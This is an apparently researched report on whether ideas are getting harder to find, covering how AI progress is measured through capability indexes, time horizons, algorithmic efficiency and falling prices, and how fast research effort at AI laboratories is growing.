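Lower ability alone cannot explain the declines in the case studies. If the average ability of chip researchers had halved since 1971, effort would still have risen ninefold with no increase in the percentage growth of chip density. Under the same assumption, effort in corn and soybeans would have risen more than elevenfold.

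### Finding ideas and profiting from them

Research might produce as many ideas as before, while each idea adds less to the economy. Fort and colleagues test this by separately examining how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. They measure ideas by patents, which they match to US Census Bureau records on private companies from 1977 to 2021. These records include small and unlisted companies, which most earlier studies missed.

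Among all these companies, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose by about half between the late 1970s and the 2010s. Among publicly traded companies, the group in which Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity, this ratio ended slightly below where it started. Fort and colleagues also counted citations from other companies and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures ended higher per dollar of R&D than they began, even among publicly traded companies.

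Fort and colleagues then followed individual companies over time. In the late 1970s, a company that raised its R&D by 10 percent typically obtained about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, a company that did so typically obtained about 4.6 percent more. They also checked whether companies were getting fewer patents over time for the same research, and found a clear long-term decline in only two of 18 tests using different measures of patents and research.

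The connection between patents and growth did not weaken either. In the five years from 1977, a company whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points faster growth in sales per worker. In the five years from 2012, the difference was 3.7 points. The growth that patents did not explain declined. Between 2007 and 2017, new patents predicted about 4 percentage points of sales growth among patenting companies, but changes in the wider economy and in the size and age of these companies reduced growth by about 4 points.

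Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because the largest companies keep competitors from using their ideas. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 working paper from the Census Bureau, reports a similar pattern in manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. Research became much more effective at raising a company's own productivity, but its results became obsolete sooner and competition between companies' technologies increased. If one company's gain is partly another's loss, the returns to each company's research can rise without faster growth overall. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* summarises this position by suggesting that ideas may have become harder to sell.

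These results conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than they appear to, because the two groups measure different things. Patents per dollar measure the absolute gain per unit of effort. Without crowding, this gain rises whenever β is below 1, even if ideas are becoming harder to find in the percentage sense. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that getting more patents from more research does not guarantee a higher growth rate of the patent stock. They find that the growth rate of the national stock did rise over the period. But R&D almost tripled, so the growth rate would also have had to almost triple for research productivity to stay constant.

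Patents are also an uncertain measure of ideas. New Things Under the Sun points out that inventors seem to patent a larger share of their inventions than they used to, and that a small share of patents accounts for most of the value. It describes a 2022 study in which Kalyani classed about 15 percent of patents as creative because they contained unusually many new technical terms. Companies with creative patents tended to have faster productivity growth, but other patents generally showed no such link. Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had been getting worse, their connection with growth should have weakened, and it did not. But this connection is only a correlation, and a company may patent more because it expects to grow.

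The distinction between finding ideas and profiting from them matters most for the economy-wide and company figures, which measure progress by output or sales. It does not explain the decline in research productivity for chips or corn, because transistor density and yield per acre improve whether or not anyone makes money from them.

The answer also affects what to expect from AI that does research. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from a think tank where one of Fort's co-authors works, argues that if low gains per researcher are the main constraint on growth, a large supply of artificial researchers is what the economy needs. If something else holds growth back, adding researchers may achieve much less.

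### New technologies that replace old ones

When a case study follows one technology for decades and finds falling research productivity, the decline may only show that the technology is ageing. Suppose every new technology improves quickly for ten years and then slows down, and researchers regularly move on to the next one. Each case study would show falling productivity, even if research as a whole remained as productive as ever.

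Some of the patent evidence fits this account. Breakthrough patents surged with personal computers and the internet in the late 1980s and 1990s, dropped sharply, and had begun to recover by about 2010. They also shifted to other industries, with manufacturers' share falling from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s. Fort and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Teng, which found that chemists were discovering fewer new molecular building blocks for drugs, but that new drugs combining known ones made up for this.

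Bloom and colleagues answer the objection with their data on companies. A company can abandon an old product and develop a new one, and its sales will reflect both decisions. If new technologies regularly restored research productivity, it should have fallen less in companies than in single products. But companies' research productivity fell by a factor of nine on average over three decades.

This answer is only partial, because a company must have existed for three decades to enter that comparison, and new technologies often come from young companies. Fort and colleagues find that companies aged 11 to 15 produced an unusually large share of breakthrough patents in the 2010s. The economy-wide figures include every new technology, whoever develops it, and they show a long decline with a slight improvement in the 1990s, around the time of the computer and internet boom. This pattern is consistent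 with new technologies interrupting the decline without ending it, but total factor productivity is too unreliable a measure to confirm that.

### What survives, and what carries over to a new field

In chips, corn and soybeans, research effort grew many times over, and percentage growth did not rise to match. No reasonable choice of deflator, list of companies or estimate of researchers' ability removes this result. The most plausible explanation in these cases is still that ideas are getting harder to find, though crowding may also contribute. In the economy as a whole, each unit of research also comes with much less growth than it once did. How much of that fall is due to ideas getting harder to find is unknown, and the estimates of β for whole economies deserve little confidence.

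Several of these faults would affect any new field, including AI. The choice of scale matters most in a field without a natural unit of progress. Like total factor productivity, many measures of technical efficiency are estimated with a statistical model, so changing the model can change the estimate of past progress. Measuring progress by revenue mixes the quality of a company's research with its success in selling it.

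Fast growth also makes research effort harder to measure. If a field quickly hires less able or less experienced people, a count of researchers overstates the rise in effort and makes research productivity look worse than it is. Omitting the field's early contributors from the count has the same effect. But studying only a technology's early years can make productivity look better than it is, if researchers are still making the easy discoveries.

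## How is the output of AI research measured?

AI has no unit of progress as simple as bushels per acre or transistors per chip, so researchers rely on four kinds of measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon measure what a model can do. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much computing it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance, and the price of use measures how much it costs to run a model at that level. All four show rapid progress, but at very different rates.

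### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored by the percentage a model gets right. The best models often get close to the maximum score on a new benchmark within a year or two, and early models score close to zero on hard benchmarks, so researchers can't use a single benchmark to compare models released many years apart.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. Suppose models A and B took an easy test, and models B and C took a hard one. B's two results indicate how much harder the second test is, which makes it possible to compare A with C. Epoch AI's index uses this method with continually updated data. Its core is one equation:

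score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the difficulty of the benchmark. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues estimated the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

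The scores determine only how capabilities and difficulties compare with one another. Adding 10 to every C and every D would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, which they did by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, the equation predicts that a model with a capability of 0 gets half of WinoGrande right, a model at 1 gets 73 percent and a model at 2 gets 88 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

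The published index sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the same convention for an index of mathematical ability. GPT-4's score converts to about 125 on this scale. The same test results therefore give a gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 of 20 percent on this scale and 66 percent on the other. Cunningham and colleagues use a third convention, which defines capability as the exponential of the published index, so the same results give an increase by a factor of about 70 billion.

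Because the ECI's zero and unit are arbitrary, its percentage growth rate has no fixed meaning and can't be divided by research effort to measure research productivity. Comparing differences is safer, because the ratio of two differences is the same for any choice of zero and unit. For example, the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was slightly larger than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Cunningham and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. That is four-fifths of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. These comparisons still depend on the S-shaped curve being a good description of how scores rise.

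A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing faults in real software, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Google's Gemini models show roughly the reverse pattern. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Mathematics and reasoning are probably over-represented, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. The index does not measure a model's speed or running cost.

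The biggest problem for measuring research is that the ECI also rises with training compute, even when methods stay the same.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success.

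If a model completes 90 percent of ten-minute tasks and 10 percent of 24-hour tasks, the fitted curve passes through 50 percent at two hours. The same model's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate is only about 25 minutes, so a time horizon means little without its success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent also cannot reliably replace a person for two hours, since it fails half of the tasks of that length.

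Time has a natural zero, so a doubling of the time horizon is a doubling in any unit. This makes growth rates easier to calculate than with the ECI. But the doublings are not necessarily equally difficult or useful. Going from one minute to two may take much less research than going from one day to two, or it may take more. Like the ECI, the time horizon also rises when a company spends more on training compute.

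In practice, the two measures are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores account for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. An increase of one unit on their scale corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long, and the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 corresponds to one nearly 50 times as long. When both measures show fast progress, the second therefore adds less evidence than an unrelated measure would.

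The time horizon measure also has an upper limit, which became a practical problem in 2026. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Long tasks are expensive to prepare because skilled people have to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, its 50 percent point lies beyond anything METR has tested. The estimate then depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few difficult tasks, and one more success or failure can change it a lot.

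### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is meant to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. Researchers don't observe it directly, so they usually estimate it as the part of capability gains that growth in training compute does not explain, much as economists estimate total factor productivity.

The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues shows how this works with models of different dates and sizes. They assume that

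C = k · log F + b

where F is the training compute and C is the capability score. The number k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compare models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same methods and data. They had enough information for three families of models from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), which gave an average k of 0.168. They then calculated b for other models by subtraction, and found that among the most capable models it rose by about 0.30 a year.

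With this value of k, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score. Suppose a company releases a model that used ten times the compute of its predecessor from a year earlier and scores 0.69 higher. Compute accounts for 0.39 of the gain, which leaves 0.30 for better methods. To get that 0.30 from compute instead, the company would have needed about six times as much compute (e^(0.30/0.168)). Algorithmic efficiency in this example rose sixfold in a year, which matches Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the real models.

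The estimate of growth in algorithmic efficiency is very sensitive to k. Using LLaMA 2 gives a k of 0.20 and efficiency growth of a factor of 4 a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a factor of 20. A lower k means that compute adds less to capability, so better methods must explain more of the gain. Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 differs. Their full range runs from a factor of 1 a year, which would mean no progress, to a factor of 50.

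Anything compute does not explain is counted in b, including better training data that a company bought. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Errors in the compute figures also affect b, and those figures have become less certain for models released since 2024.

### Why the estimates range from 1.5 to 60 times a year

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

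Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of yearly improvement across the whole process of developing a model. They attribute a 3.5-fold estimate to Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, and a 10-fold estimate to a 2026 essay by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual improvements experimentally and found lower figures.

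| Estimate | What it covers | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), small models | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 1.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), largest models | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.1 to 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Whole development process | 3.5 times |
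| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | Many benchmarks | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), models with the best methods | Many benchmarks | 9 times (3 to 40) |
| Anson Ho (2026) | Whole development process | 10 times |
| Catching up with an existing capability | Benchmark average, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The estimates differ partly because they measure performance differently. The lower ones concern pretraining, the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. This can raise benchmark scores a lot without making the model better at predicting text. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But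 reasoning models need more compute to run, which is not counted in training compute.

The estimate of 16 to 60 times a year measures how quickly developers catch up with performance that others have already reached. For each level of a benchmark average, it tracks how fast the smallest amount of training compute needed to reach that level has fallen. Developers who are catching up know that the target is achievable, and they can train a small model on the output of a larger one. The compute recorded for the small model leaves out the compute the larger one needed. The results also vary widely by level of performance, with compute falling by a factor of anywhere from about 2 to about 30,000 a year and a median of 16. Catch-up rates are useful for predicting how soon competitors will match a new model, but they probably overstate how quickly better methods improve the best models.

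The evidence is most consistent with algorithmic progress at the frontier of between 2 and 10 times a year. The lower part of this range fits pretraining up to 2023, and the upper part fits recent models when all their training after pretraining is included. The higher recent estimates do not by themselves show that progress has accelerated, because they also cover more kinds of improvement.

### Progress that depends on scale

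Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced the gains. They trained small language models, with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and replaced modern components with older ones to see how much more compute the models needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as a good model of the kind in use before 2017, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they could not test brought the total to about 76 times, or about 1.5 times a year over eleven years. Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times.

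Most of the missing progress appears only in larger models. The biggest change was the replacement of the LSTM, an older design for processing text, by the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and today's language models are built on. In the experiments, ten times as much compute reduced an LSTM's avoidable prediction error by 14 percent and a Transformer's by 19 percent, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

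Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the largest models of 2023 and estimate that moving to early Transformers helped as much as using 352 times the compute. Dividing compute better between a larger model and more training data was worth another 3.7 times. With all other improvements included, the total is about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. (This is from a revised version of the paper; Cunningham and colleagues cite 2.5 times a year.) The total is uncertain because it extends results from small models to vastly larger ones. If the difference between the two trends were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times.

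Some algorithmic progress therefore exists only because compute grew. If a laboratory had adopted the Transformer in 2017, stopped all research and bought more computing every year, its algorithmic efficiency would have kept rising relative to an LSTM but not relative to its own 2017 methods. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of modern models of increasing size, whose efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers.

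The usual estimates of research productivity credit each year's gain to that year's researchers, even if it comes from using an old invention on a larger scale. If compute stopped growing, measured algorithmic progress would slow even if researchers worked as well as before. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a model in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing until the laboratory has more compute.

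Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a reason to doubt that this limit is fixed. Laboratories may have found methods that suit large models because those were the models they expected to train. With a fixed amount of compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs. One piece of evidence for this comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who report that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or 2.5 times a year. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards.

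### The price of a fixed level of performance

Another approach is to track the price of the cheapest model available at each point in time that reaches a given score. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI did this in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026) for five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. According to a column in the Hindustan Times, they found that the price fell about 47 percent each quarter, or 13-fold each year. Prices fell 50 to 52 percent a quarter for mathematics and 39 to 43 percent for game-based puzzles.

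Emberson and Roodman calculate that the price of AI is falling 4 times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing fell, 18 times as fast as that of lithium-ion batteries and 54 times as fast as that of electricity. If these ratios compare continuously compounded rates, the price of AI falls by as much in three months as the price of DNA sequencing did in a year. On the same assumption, the price of batteries fell by about 13 percent a year and that of electricity by about 5 percent.

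Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. Some earlier studies compared prices per token, the small unit of text for which AI companies charge. Reasoning models can have a low price per token but use many more tokens, so the price per token overstates the savings.

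Prices fall fastest for the newest capabilities. In Emberson and Roodman's data, the price of a new level of performance falls by about 66 percent a quarter at first and about 32 percent a quarter after two years, equivalent to about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. An average for AI as a whole therefore depends on the mix of new and old capabilities it includes.

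Prices fall because methods improve, but also because chips become cheaper and competition reduces profit margins. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so sellers cannot charge much more than the computing costs. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they estimate that better methods cut prices by a factor of about 3 each year. This figure measures the efficiency of running a model, which can improve at a different rate from the efficiency of training one.

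Even that figure does not measure research productivity, because it leaves out the cost of the research. If research effort grows while prices fall at a steady rate, research productivity is declining.

Matching last year's AI performance now costs much less, but exceeding it costs much more. According to separate work by Epoch AI cited in the Hindustan Times column, the cost of training frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. In the data of Gundlach and colleagues (2026), the cost of running the best models has also grown, by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year. They estimate that scores on GPQA-Diamond would have improved about half as fast if the cost of running the benchmark had stayed the same.

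### Training for the test

Benchmark-specific training can distort all four measures. If a company trains a model on problems that resemble a benchmark, the model's score can rise without a similar improvement in other work. The higher score raises the ECI and any estimate of algorithmic efficiency based on the same scores. A cheap model can also reach a given score sooner, so the price appears to fall faster. Training on short, clearly defined software tasks like those in METR's set can likewise inflate time horizons.

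Such training inflates the measured growth rate when newer models receive more of it than older ones did. If it added the same amount to every model's ECI score, the differences between models would stay the same, and so would the growth rate. Newer models likely do receive more, because companies now rely more on reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems and the training rewards successful attempts, so it works best where a computer can check the answers.

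Epoch AI found evidence that recent progress has been uneven in this way. The ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematical benchmarks all rose faster after reasoning models appeared, and all three draw heavily on mathematics or programming, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to write working code for an unusual problem without outside tools. The result is suggestive, but Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

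Success on checkable problems can still be real progress, since a model that writes better software is useful even if it has not improved at anything else. Emberson and Roodman also conclude that training for benchmarks cannot by itself explain the fall in prices. But the bias is hard to remove because companies rarely publish what they trained their models on. Tests of text prediction are less biased in this way because they do not reward skill at a particular kind of problem, but they do not measure most of what later training adds.

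## How much effort goes into AI research, and how fast is it growing?

AI companies rarely publish their research budgets, so most figures come from press reports about documents shown to investors, counts of employees and chips, and, since January 2026, accounts that a few companies published before selling shares. These figures suggest that research effort at the leading laboratories has grown roughly threefold a year, and faster at Anthropic in 2026.

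### Researchers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used headcounts from the data company PitchBook. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that these counts grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year at Anthropic and OpenAI between 2022 and 2024, and they cite the same rate from Epoch AI for all staff at frontier laboratories between 2023 and 2025.

Anthropic's growth has since stayed in that range. The company filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* on 2 November 2026, before its first public share sale. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, it had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, 2.7 times as many as a year earlier.

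All these figures include salespeople and office staff as well as researchers. If a company expanded its sales team faster than its research team, its figure overstates the growth in research.

### Computing and data

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that about 90 percent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development (R&D) compute went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. The spending data came from reports in The Information and The New York Times on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute that year and to record $1 billion for research compute, a cost it spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, which gives $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. It estimated that the final training runs of released models cost only about $500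 million of that total.

Experiments clearly took most of the money, though the exact percentage is uncertain. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the cost of the final runs. Epoch AI's assumptions about the number of chips, the length of the run and the price of chip time give a cost of between about $130 million and $1.2 billion for that model. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion.

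*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and excluding that model's family lowers it to 12.2 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios from Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models. These figures are mostly shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the arithmetic performed, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

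OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. For 2026, the company has committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds, roughly triple its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use of its models rose 4.9-fold, from about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reached this estimate by subtracting other uses from the total in Anthropic's first filing. Anthropic had far less compute than OpenAI in 2025, so its growth rate may be unusually high.

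A wider measure is the computing capacity of all the world's AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates is growing 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues use this rate for experimental compute. It is a rough substitute because, according to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. A laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world total if its share increases.

The compute used for final training runs has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, according to a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This compute is not part of research effort, and it can fall while research expands. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, although its R&D compute spending nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

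Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of spending on purchased data, such as expert-written answers and practice problems. In Epoch AI's breakdown of MiniMax's accounts for the first nine months of 2025, 27 percent of expenses went to things other than compute and staff, so spending on data could be large. An analyst who leaves data out of research effort credits researchers with gains that came from purchased data.

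| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at frontier laboratories | 2022–2025 | 2 to 3 times |
| Staff at Anthropic | September 2025 to September 2026 | 2.7 times |
| OpenAI's spending on R&D compute | 2024–2025 | 1.8 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use | first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 4.9 times |
| World AI computing capacity | recent years | 3.3 times |
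| Compute in final training runs | since 2010 | 4 to 5 times |
| Purchased data | – | unknown |

AI agents are a further input, but no laboratory has published their share of research spending.

### Combining the inputs

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending:

growth of effort = sum of (share of spending × growth rate of input)

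The growth rates are continuously compounded. With yearly growth factors, the equivalent is to raise each factor to the power of its share and multiply the results. Suppose a laboratory spends 30 percent of its research budget on researchers, 60 percent on experimental compute and 10 percent on data. In one year, its research staff grows 2.5-fold, its experimental compute 3.5-fold and its data 2-fold. Effort then grows by a factor of

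2.5^0.3 × 3.5^0.6 × 2^0.1 ≈ 3.0

Swapping the shares of researchers and compute would give a result of 2.7. The shares make little difference because staff and compute grew at similar rates. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have grown about threefold a year, so on their figures effort also grew about threefold a year, whatever the shares.

The weights given to staff and compute matter more for Anthropic in 2026. With staff growing 2.7-fold and compute spending 4.9-fold, effort grows 4.1-fold if compute has 70 percent of the weight and 3.2-fold if it has 30 percent, before adjusting for the price of computing.

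Spending figures suggest that compute should get more weight than staff. Based on Epoch AI's figures for 2025, staff made up 25 percent of combined spending on staff and R&D compute at MiniMax and 28 percent at Z.ai. The share at Anthropic was at most 41 percent, which is an upper bound because the staff figure includes other costs. Including employees who do no research makes these staff shares too high, while counting final training runs as research makes them too low.

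Most other research relies far more on people than AI research does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses US government data in which labour accounts for about 70 percent of R&D spending. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson report that equipment accounts for 3 to 20 percent of research spending in most scientific and technical fields at US universities. From a study of two computer vision tasks, they estimate that research using deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was about five times as capital-intensive as US research in science and engineering.

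### Why spending shares can serve as weights

If a laboratory divides its budget well, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, which is the percentage by which research effort rises with 1 percent more of that input. Suppose the laboratory spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on researchers, and an extra dollar spent on either adds the same amount of effort. One percent more compute costs $600,000 and 1 percent more researchers costs $400,000, so compute accounts for 60 percent of the effort added by increasing both. If 1 percent more of both raises effort by 1 percent, compute's elasticity is 0.6.

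That last condition is harmless. If doubling every input less than doubles progress, the exponent λ in the idea production function captures the difference.

The first condition, that an extra dollar buys the same amount of research from either input, can easily fail when compute is scarce. Anthropic said in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". If a laboratory can't get more chips at the price it pays, another 1 percent of compute is worth more than its cost, so compute's share of spending understates its importance. Timing is another problem. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its 2026 spending partly reflects what managers expected in early 2025.

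Even accurate weights apply only to fairly small or balanced changes. If a laboratory multiplied its computing by 100 but kept the same researchers, further computing would probably become less valuable, and the old weights would be wrong.

### Two price indexes, two histories

When analysts estimate research effort from spending, the choice of price index can matter as much as the spending data. Suppose a laboratory triples its research spending every year, while wages rise 10 percent a year and the price of computing falls 30 percent. One analyst divides spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues did for other fields. Another divides it by an index weighted one third to wages and two thirds to computing, which falls about 19 percent a year.

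| Year | Spending | Effort, adjusted for wages | Effort, adjusted with the mixed index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.4 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 20 | 50 |

If the laboratory's algorithms improved at a constant rate, research productivity would have fallen 20-fold by the first measure and 50-fold by the second. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the return to research, r, would be 1.1 by the first measure and 0.84 by the second.

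The mixed index suits AI better, but it requires an estimate of what laboratories pay for computing. Whitfill and Wu matched each laboratory with its cloud provider and the chips it probably used, then calculated the rental price per arithmetic operation. They had to guess the exact mix of chips.

The price a laboratory pays for computing can also rise while chips improve. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year agreements, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Its compute and infrastructure expenses were 4.8 times as high as a year earlier, compared with 4 times in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Some of this acceleration therefore reflects higher prices. The third-quarter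 expenses would have bought 6.9 times as much computing as a year earlier if Anthropic's average price per operation had fallen 30 percent over the year, but only 4 times as much if it had risen 20 percent.

The arithmetic operation may not be the right unit either. Some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, so laboratories test them in runs close to the size of their best models, and those runs need more compute every year. If research compute grows 3.3-fold a year and the largest models' training compute grows 4- to 5-fold, the number of full-size experiments a laboratory can run falls by 18 to 34 percent a year. Experimental capacity may therefore have shrunk by this measure, even though the number of operations has grown enormously. This matters less the better researchers can predict the results of large runs from small ones.

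### What the figures leave out and wrongly include

Counting only frontier laboratories leaves out universities, open-source projects and smaller companies. Suppose the laboratories' effort grows from 10 units to 30 in a year, while everyone else's grows from 30 to 36. The laboratories' effort has tripled, but the field's total has risen by only 65 percent. If outside research contributed a lot to progress, counting only the laboratories exaggerates the fall in research productivity.

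Ideas also pass between companies through publications, rumours and departing staff, and companies can learn directly from a rival's model. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A company that copies in this way appears more productive than its own spending could explain. It should also need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its R&D compute. Denain and Wu found a larger share at MiniMax, but not clearly at Z.ai, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. Epoch AI notes that both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not removed the need to experiment.

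The figures also omit research by chip designers, which is a more awkward omission. Their work lowers the price of an operation, which appears in the figures as extra effort by AI laboratories, even though the laboratories did not pay for the chip research separately. This is appropriate for calculating what a laboratory gets from its own budget, but the total research behind AI would also have to include the chipmakers' R&D.

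Computing that serves customers is the largest item that analysts may wrongly count as research. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on it in 2024, and Epoch AI kept that spending separate from R&D. Including it can overstate or understate growth in research. At Anthropic, total compute spending rose 3.8-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but the cost of serving paying customers rose only 2.3-fold, so the total understates the growth in research. Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and does not publish how it divides them. Tom's Hardware's research figure includes final training runs and employees' everyday use of Claude.

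### Can computing replace researchers?

If laboratories can use more researchers in place of more computing, they can keep expanding research when chips are scarce. If every idea needs a large experiment, extra researchers will mostly wait for computing time. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, written s here. Whitfill and Wu combine research compute (K) and researchers' work (L) as follows:

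effort = (γ · K^((s−1)/s) + (1−γ) · L^((s−1)/s))^(s/(s−1))

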